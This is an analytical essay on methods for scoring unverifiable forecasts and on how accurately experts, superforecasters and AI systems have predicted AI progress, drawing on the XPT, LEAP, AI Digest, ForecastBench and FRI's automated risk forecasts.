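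The result is encouraging, but the test favored reciprocal scoring more than a real panel would. As Lehmann points out, participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters rather than of a group like their own, and they could reasonably expect superforecasters to be much closer to the truth than they were. The instructions also told participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, so some may simply have followed that advice without thinking about what the superforecasters would say.

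### Forecasting the effects of COVID-19 policies

A second study applied the method to questions with no observable answer. In summer 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Over two weeks, the forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths as things stood and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies, assuming that the government acted immediately and everything else stayed the same. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close her estimates were to the other team's median.

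The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 (identical rankings would give 1). The forecasters expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths that year, about 48,000. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent none in 2020. Like the forecasters, later researchers found relatively little benefit from banning large gatherings or from contact tracing. They found weaker support for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy, but the orders they studied were often less strict than the one the forecasters considered.

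Agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they were right, since they could read the same epidemiological models. Their forecasts of total deaths, which can be checked, were poor. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000 deaths, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The US had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. A forecaster who expected this would have lost money by saying so, because her bonus depended on the other team's forecasts.

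### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. She then receives two scores. One rewards her for predicting the shares accurately. The other rewards her for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted:

Score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

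The average here is a geometric mean. If 30% of experts say "yes" to a question and the average prediction was that 20% would, everyone who said "yes" scores ln(30/20), or 0.41. If the average prediction for "no" was 80%, those who said "no" score ln(70/80), or −0.13.

An honest answer can score higher under this rule because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose experts know that either 60% or 20% of them privately believe AI will do most office work by 2060, and they consider the two cases equally likely. An expert who holds this belief has some evidence that it is common, so she raises the chance of the 60% case to 75% and predicts that half of the experts will say "yes". An expert who doesn't hold it lowers that chance to 33% and predicts that a third will.

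The believers therefore expect the average prediction for "yes" to be too low, because it includes the skeptics' lower predictions. The table shows the score each expert expects for her answer if everyone else is honest.

| What she believes | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do most office work | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| AI won't | −0.28 | 0.05 |

The example works only if everyone starts from the same beliefs and people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it. The group must also be large, and the other members must answer honestly. These assumptions are demanding for a panel of economists and AI engineers, who may start from very different beliefs.

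The method also works only with a fixed list of answers, so an organizer would have to divide a quantity into ranges. In a study of energy prices that Lehmann describes, experts who forecast that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25% would have scored well, as would those who forecast a rise of 51% or more, but those who forecast a rise in between would have lost points. These scores make no sense as a measure of accuracy and suggest that the experts didn't meet the method's assumptions.

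Much of the evidence for the truth serum is evidence for the effect of telling people that they will earn the most by being truthful. Researchers usually give this assurance without explaining the formula. In one experiment, people who had to pay gave away 44% of their earnings, while those who only had to say what they would give claimed 77%, or 47% if they had received the assurance. The assurance seems to work, but it would presumably work with any formula or none, and it may be false if other people aren't honest. A panel that lasts for years has more to lose than a one-off survey if its members learn that the assurance may be false.

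### Choice matching

*Honesty via Choice-Matching*, by Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, proposes an incentive meant to be easier to explain. Each person answers a multiple-choice question whose answer nobody can check, then does a second task that the organizer can score. Her payment is a weighted average of her own score on the second task and the average score of the other people who chose the same answer as she did.

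Suppose the first question is again whether AI will do most office work by 2060, and the second asks for the chance that an AI system will pass a demanding test of office work next year. People who believe the long-range claim all answer 70% to the second question, and the skeptics all answer 20%. The organizer scores answers as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better, and weights the two parts of the payment equally.

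A believer expects a score of 0.79 for her own 70% forecast. If she answers the long-range question honestly, the others in her group will have the same expected score, so her expected payment is also 0.79. If she pretends to be a skeptic, she is matched with people who forecast 20%. Given her own beliefs, she expects them to score only 0.54, which lowers her expected payment to 0.665.

This works only if people with different long-range views give different answers to the second question, and people with the same view give roughly the same answer. If believers and skeptics both said 70%, people could lie about their view without lowering their payment. At least one other person must also choose each possible answer, or the payment is zero.

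In the standard version, the second task is to predict how other respondents will answer the first question, so the organizer can pay people right away. LEAP could use its near-term forecasts as the second task instead, but it would need good cruxes. A poor choice can easily weaken the method. Lehmann reports that a study in Warsaw linked residents' willingness to pay for solar panels to donations for reforestation, but only 54% of participants thought the two went together, and 25% thought people who would pay more for one would pay less for the other.

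### Consensus, private information and shared mistakes

The most obvious objection to reciprocal scoring is that people may predict the consensus instead of the truth. After the COVID-19 tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who answered an anonymous survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't. Seven of the 19 also said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Karger and colleagues reply that those who hadn't always reported their exact beliefs put the average gap between their beliefs and their forecasts at only 15%, and that people have little reason to expect bias from a group with a strong record.

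This reply is less convincing for a standing panel that publishes its results. When FRI repeats a question, a panelist can look up last year's median and submit it again. If many did so, the forecasts would barely change, and the panel would appear to have stable views.

Repetition can also teach people to cheat. Lehmann describes an experiment with a related method in which players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. People on a flat fee were more honest. But the game made coordination easy, and telling the truth took no effort, unlike making a careful forecast. Organizers can make collusion harder by keeping the groups anonymous and using more than two of them.

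Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that others lack. Suppose published evidence points to a 10% risk, but a lab employee has seen results that convince her it is 30%. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other group knows about those results and will say 30%, her best answer under squared error is 15% (0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10%).

The suggested remedy is large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the person who finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. LEAP's panelists answer separately, and a lab employee may not be allowed to share what she knows.

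Shared mistakes are the hardest problem, because comparing forecasters with one another can't reveal an error they all make. Choosing people with good records and combining their forecasts should make such errors smaller, but the COVID-19 forecasters had excellent records too. The XPT's experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so scoring them against one another would have favored people who made the same mistake. Organizers should therefore rescore any forecast once its outcome is known.

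### Finding good forecasters early

Organizers can also use other people's forecasts to identify skilled panelists without tying pay to the score, so panelists have no reason to game it. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that comparing forecasters with their peers can identify talented ones before any event resolves. Everyone in that experiment forecast the same events at the same time, as in a LEAP wave. *The forecasting proficiency test* reports that intersubjective methods are almost as good at evaluating forecasters as actual results.

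Lehmann describes work by Pavel Atanasov's team that scored forecasters' answers to resolved questions against the outcomes, and their answers to unresolved questions against the combined forecasts of others. Using both scores predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than using past results alone, especially when few questions had resolved. But the comparison with others' forecasts was very informative in one of the team's two datasets and barely informative in the other.

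The XPT asked participants to predict what other superforecasters and experts would say. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the top fifth at this task put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for those in the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may understand the arguments better, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high estimate will often predict the group badly, whether or not she is right about extinction.

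### What LEAP has done so far

In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues said that no questions in LEAP's first three waves used intersubjective scoring, but that they planned to explore it in later waves, with reciprocal scoring and choice matching as possible methods. FRI was also running experiments to test which method best encourages accuracy while remaining clear to forecasters. It is unclear whether LEAP has used such scoring since, or what the experiments found.

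FRI can use an actual vote to score LEAP's questions about the panel's later opinion, such as the disputed one about progress scenarios. These questions therefore don't need an intersubjective method, although the vote may be wrong about AI.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and concludes that there is still too little evidence to recommend any of them for use in science, policy or business. An organizer who wants to try one anyway could start with reciprocal scoring, which is the easiest to explain. She should divide each type of expert at random between the two groups. If computer scientists had to predict the forecasts of a group of economists, they would report what they think economists believe instead of their own views. The organizer should also collect each panelist's own forecast first, without a prize for accuracy, and pay only for the prediction of the other group's median.

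## How accurate such forecasts have been

LEAP is too new to have much of a track record, so most of the evidence on the accuracy of similar forecasts comes from the XPT (FRI's 2022 tournament) and AI Digest's survey of AI progress in 2025. LEAP adds a few forecasts whose dates have passed and several more that actual results have already exceeded.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

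Three of the AI results were scores on language-model tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages). A fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to these outcomes.

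| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups gave each result less than a 50% chance, and the superforecasters were further off every time. A post co-written by the journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised machine learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people.

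Giving 10% to an event that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake, since such events should happen one time in ten. Four unlikely events all happening is stronger evidence of error. The four results weren't independent, because a better language model tends to do better on all these tests. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But even if a single advance had decided all four, that chance could be no higher than the chance of the least likely result, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.

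Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were further off on both questions, perhaps because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field. That would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

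### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like the gap between the middle of a class and the third percentile.

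Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat a simple trend forecast. These results support LEAP's practice of publishing medians and suggest that FRI should print a trend forecast beside each one.

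The overall parity is little evidence of who forecasts AI better. Always predicting no change looks very accurate on questions about nuclear war and very inaccurate on questions about benchmark scores, so an average across both mostly reflects how many of each the organizers asked.

### AI Digest's survey of 2025

The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey came mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of them had five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

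Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting scores, so the table gives the later ones.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
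| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

This is a good record on benchmarks, though the FrontierMath result makes the group look a little more accurate than it was. Forecasts made before the o3 announcement had a median about 30% below the outcome, and later ones had a median about 10% above it. The overall median was close to the outcome because these errors offset each other.

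Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Others thought the test was hard and didn't look at how fast scores had been rising.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because its starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to that number, they would have forecast about $22 billion, which is still well short. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, but many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

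Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. These ranges contained the answer 87% of the time for SWE-Bench Verified but only 58% of the time for revenue, so respondents were overconfident about revenue, the question they understood least well.

The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both rose. The median forecast was only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that rating rose too. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

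Specialists have also underestimated existing models. The blog Daily Planet quotes a press report on another FRI study, from 2025, which asked when AI would match a top team of human virologists. The median biologist said 2030 and the median forecaster said 2034, but when the researchers tested o3, it was already at that level. An organizer can reduce this kind of error by testing current models before writing the background material.

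AI Digest has collected forecasts for 2026 as well, which it can score once the year is over.

### Do accurate forecasters hold different views of the long run?

So far, the XPT's most accurate forecasters don't share a view of long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found that short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with estimates of each risk by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, which is a different skill, did give lower extinction risks.

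Luck has a large effect on scores over only 38 questions, which weakens any correlation with those scores and could hide a real link between skill and beliefs about risk. Suppose only a fifth of the variation in participants' scores reflects skill, and the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk is 0.3. The measured correlation would be about 0.3 × √0.2, or 0.13. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of that size, so researchers would probably miss the link.

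AI Digest's survey also found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.39). Epoch AI offers a plausible reason. Some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast as everyone else does. But they think the scores are weaker evidence of when machines will be able to replace workers, and benchmark results can't settle that disagreement.

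This is awkward for LEAP, which mixes near and distant questions on the assumption that such a link exists. The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%.

### LEAP's first deadlines

As of early December 2026, FRI doesn't appear to have published an accuracy report on LEAP or announced how any of its early questions resolved. The closest substitute is by a panelist, Todd (2026), whose article *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compares his own and other people's forecasts with events. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and admits that he rushed his forecasts. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, so the article provides useful figures but doesn't cover a fair sample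 of LEAP's questions.

Outcomes are available for two forecasts whose dates have passed, both for the end of 2025.

The first is the FrontierMath score, which the median expert forecast would be 31%. The result in Epoch AI's tests was 40.7%. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 23.3% and 41.3%, so the result fell just inside that range. But three-quarters of the experts had a best guess of 37.5% or less.

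The next table shows the pinball loss, which LEAP uses to score quantiles, for the typical forecasts and two simple baselines. Lower is better. "No change" repeats the 19% that panelists saw as the current record. "Straight line" continues the rise from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025.

| Forecast | 25% point | 50% point | 75% point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 23.3 | 31 | 41.3 | 9.4 |
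| Straight line | 34 | 34 | 34 | 10.1 |
| Median member of the public | 20 | 27 | 35 | 16.3 |
| No change | 19 | 19 | 19 | 32.6 |

The experts were clearly more accurate than the public, but only slightly more accurate than a straight-line extrapolation of the past trend. That resembles the XPT result, although one question is weak evidence.

The second forecast was of the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. The median expert forecast 4%, with a typical range of 2.5% to 6%. Todd gives the outcome as 5.7%, which is again inside the range but higher than most experts' best guesses.

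The experts forecast too low a level of AI use but too much growth. Their 4% forecast was double the baseline they had seen, whereas actual use grew by only 39% from the revised baseline of 4.1%, if the two figures are comparable. Under LEAP's rules, only the level counts.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Several other LEAP questions are still open, but it is already fairly clear where some of them are heading.

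| Question | Median expert forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | 55% by end of 2027, 75% by end of 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 8% in 2027, 18% in 2030 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
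| Global private AI investment | $200 billion in 2027, $260 billion in 2030 | $130 billion in 2024 |

The FrontierMath question is about the highest score reached by each date, so a weaker model next year can't lower the 94% that Todd reports. Models passed the experts' median for the end of 2030 more than four years early. Only 23% of the experts gave a best guess of 90% or higher for that date.

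Even so, the question might not resolve that way, because the 94% presumably refers to the corrected test, while LEAP's rules require the flawed April 2025 version.

The programming forecasts went out of date even faster. GPT-5.2 matched the experts' median for 2030 soon after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 above that median, at 53%. But a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

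In May, the record time horizon at 80% success on METR's measure was only about 10% below the experts' median forecast for December. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons at 50% success were doubling about every 3.6 months. If horizons at 80% success grew equally fast, closing the 10% gap would take about two weeks, and models would have passed eight hours by around October. The median expert had expected eight hours in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. However, METR's newest results come from a harder set of tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the forecasts.

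The experts' forecasts for the share of work hours that involve AI, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, still look reasonable. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year as it did from late 2024 to the end of 2025, it will reach about 9% at the end of 2027 and 13% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach about 10% and 26%. The 2027 forecast is slightly below both projections, and the 2030 forecast is between them.

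It's too early to judge the investment forecasts. For 2027, the median expert's range was $150 billion to $260 billion.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. About a year later, according to Todd, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, Navier-Stokes, which concerns the motion of fluids.

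Other forecasts were even less accurate. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving an unsolved problem of this kind by the end of 2027. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was about 2054.

LEAP's experts had disagreed widely. For 2040, a tenth of them gave a probability of 95% or more and another tenth gave 10% or less. According to Murphy and colleagues, panelists with low forecasts often argued that language models recombine what they have seen and can't supply the new concepts these problems need. A mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI didn't seem able to do such creative work at all. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. That problem later turned out to be Navier-Stokes, which a different company solved.

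The question still hasn't resolved, because the Clay Mathematics Institute has to report a solution first. The Institute's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award of a prize, and in the only case so far it took more than seven. Several panelists cited this delay as one reason for their low forecasts for 2027 and 2030, so those forecasts don't show that they expected AI to be bad at mathematics.

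The delay could reverse which experts score better. Suppose one expert gave 3% for 2027 and another gave 45%. If FRI counts the solution as in time, their Brier scores are 0.94 and 0.30, and the second expert does much better. If the Institute is still waiting at the deadline and FRI resolves the question "no", the scores are 0.0009 and 0.20, and the first expert does better. The question would then have rewarded knowledge of the prize rules. The 2040 date should avoid this problem, since even another seven-year wait would end in 2033 or 2034.

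### Forecasts that ran too fast

Not all forecasts underestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described rapid progress toward superintelligence and made many specific predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which meant that developments they had expected to take a year would take about 18 months. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

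The reported average of 65% comes from grouping similar predictions before averaging. If every prediction counts equally, the average is 75% and the median is 84%.

Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's rate at about $65 billion for that month. He also thinks AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took between six and 18 months.

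Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of real tasks its systems complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which are less common in ordinary work.

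If Naam is right, a forecaster could predict progress that is both too slow on FrontierMath and too fast in office work. His data cover only a few months inside companies that build AI, so they are a poor guide to offices in general. Still, a panel interested in economic effects should ask about this kind of evidence.

### Capabilities and economic effects

Most errors in forecasting capabilities have been underestimates. The XPT's participants, LEAP's panelists and the biologists all expected less progress than occurred. AI Digest's respondents came closest, and their only clear overestimate on a benchmark was for SWE-Bench Verified.

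The economic record is more mixed. Even people who expected fast progress have underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of the year may prove too high.

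Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. They deserve some credit, but assuming no change would have done just as well. The bolder forecasts are for later years. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of more than 4%.

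Raising every LEAP forecast because the mathematics ones were too low would therefore be a mistake. Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI much sooner than forecasters expected, but not how soon that spending will change wages or total output, which also depend on how companies reorganize their work.

### How much a few linked outcomes can prove

The LEAP forecasts that results have already exceeded make the panel look worse than a complete record would, because a forecast of the highest score by a given date can prove too low before that date but can't prove too high until then. The two forecasts whose dates have passed are a fairer sample. Both medians were too low, but both outcomes were within the typical expert's range.

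The misses also overlap, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's software tasks and the Millennium Prize Problems all depend on how well AI reasons about mathematics and code. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, the four together provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions. They are good evidence that LEAP's experts underestimated AI's reasoning about mathematics and code in 2025, but weak evidence about the experts' judgment on other subjects.

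The XPT's four AI results have the same limitation. If they were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If a single advance decided all four, the ratio would be less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere in between, so the experts probably understood AI better in 2022, but it is unclear how much better.

We would learn more from a question on a different subject than from another mathematics benchmark. For 2027, LEAP's median expert expected driverless taxis to provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips, the median member of the public 5%, and the median superforecaster 2%. The outcome depends on regulators, weather and the cost of cars as well as on software, and the forecasts are far enough apart for the result to show which group was closest.

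## Using AI forecasters beside the panel

An AI system can now answer a forecasting question in minutes for a few dollars, far faster and more cheaply than an expert panel. Whether an organizer should use AI forecasts, and for what, depends mainly on how accurate they are on questions like the panel's.

### Three comparisons with people

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that organizes its research. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyzes their reasoning and produces the final probability.

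In 2026, three comparisons put such systems close to the best human forecasters.

| Comparison | Questions | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July | Yes-or-no questions from data series and prediction markets | 39 superforecasters, who answered once in July 2024 | Best AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters |
| Metaculus bots against professionals, summer | Yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions about the next few months | Team of ten professionals | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question |
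| Metaculus Cup, September | News and prices over four months | Hundreds of self-selected entrants | AI systems first, second and fifth |

Each round of ForecastBench, FRI's benchmark, has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices. The other half are "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. As Epoch AI points out, models can't have learned the answers in training, because the events haven't happened yet.

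The superforecasters and the current AI systems answered different questions, so FRI adjusts their scores for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters averaged 0.083 on the 57 resolved market questions and the market price averaged 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017 (lower is better). An AI system that beats the market by the same margin on newer questions gets the same adjusted score.

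The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that Cassi AI's system came closest to the superforecasters overall. The gap had a p-value of 0.41, so two equally accurate forecasters could easily produce one that large. On market questions alone, the system ranked above the superforecasters, the first AI system to do so. In early results, 17 AI entries also ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. The institute cautions that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age.

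Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely revised their forecasts, although they normally work in teams and update often. This objection matters to a client choosing between Good Judgment's team and an AI forecaster, but less to LEAP, whose superforecasters also answer separately and have little time to revise.

A more serious problem for a panel is that ForecastBench shows its forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, estimates that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, where coin-flip guessing scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system 76.6, but three-quarters of leaderboard entries scored no better than the price.

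FRI also runs its own simpler models, which typically score 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it. Systems that do their own research would probably lose less without the price, but ForecastBench has no such comparison for them. Few of LEAP's questions come with a well-informed market price, so parity on ForecastBench doesn't show that an AI system would match superforecasters at forecasting the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030.

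Metaculus's comparison avoids the problem of old human forecasts, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of these, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It chose the bot team by results on the questions the professionals hadn't answered, so a bot couldn't earn a place through lucky answers to the shared questions.

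Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the teams with a head-to-head version of its Peer score. If the professionals gave 60% to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%.

Wilson reports that the bot team's average was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer figure has a margin of error of plus or minus roughly six points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

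The Metaculus Cup is the weakest of the three comparisons, although it has had the most attention. The Hindustan Times explains that contestants earn the most points by being closest to the answer for longest. This rewards answering every question and updating often, which a bot can do without getting tired. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, reports that one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring contest, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The bot had beaten over a thousand people who answered fewer questions, but was slightly below the middle of the 54.

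de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. The Cup's winning system does show how cheap a strong AI forecaster has become. Jeffrey Liang built it in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

### The dispute over LEAP's forecast

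In LEAP's fifth wave, panelists forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. FRI's blog post presented the superforecasters' median as bullish.

Good Judgment objected that the post left out the panelists' doubts about the test. Their concerns included the repeated attempts, the data-heavy questions, the old human baseline, and AI's trouble with geopolitical judgment. But not every superforecaster thought the test was easy, and one expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI.

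It would have helped to ask panelists a second question, for example when they would trust an AI system as much as a team of superforecasters on a geopolitical question. Readers could then have seen how much time panelists expected between AI passing the benchmark and AI replacing human forecasters.

Less than five months after publishing the forecasts, FRI announced that AI had likely reached parity with the superforecasters. The question was about beating them rather than matching them, so the announcement doesn't settle it. Still, AI came close much sooner than the medians suggested. A straight-line extrapolation from FRI's October 2025 results, which had put parity in November 2026, was a better guide than any group's median.

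The announcement didn't end the argument either. In July, Good Judgment raised much the same objections as the panelists had earlier. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would at least replace the old baseline. Good Judgment wants a contest with teamwork, frequent updates and questions from decision makers. Both sides should agree on the rules before anyone sees the results.

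### FRI's automated risk forecasts

FRI already publishes AI forecasts on some of the same subjects as LEAP. In September 2026, it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that tracks the risk of catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and its project page, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), describe how it works:

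1. FRI takes the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family.
2. Each model chooses its own web searches and reads the sources it finds.
3. It submits probabilities for many outcomes and dates, with a short rationale and a list of its main sources.
4. FRI publishes each model's forecasts and their unweighted median.
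5. The process runs again every week.

The table compares the first published medians with those of LEAP's experts, who answered similar questions in May and June. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Outcome | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
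| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The AI forecasts are higher than the panel's in every row, and three times as high for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. But the questions weren't identical, and the models had about three more months of news. The models could also have used LEAP's published results, so the two sets of forecasts may not be independent. Nobody can yet tell which set is more accurate, and similar accuracy on short-range questions is weak evidence of similar accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100.

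The AIRO median also depends heavily on which models are in it. Opus 5 gave a 1.5% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, less than the median LEAP expert, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so if FRI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a model that agreed with Opus 5, the published figure would fall from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%.

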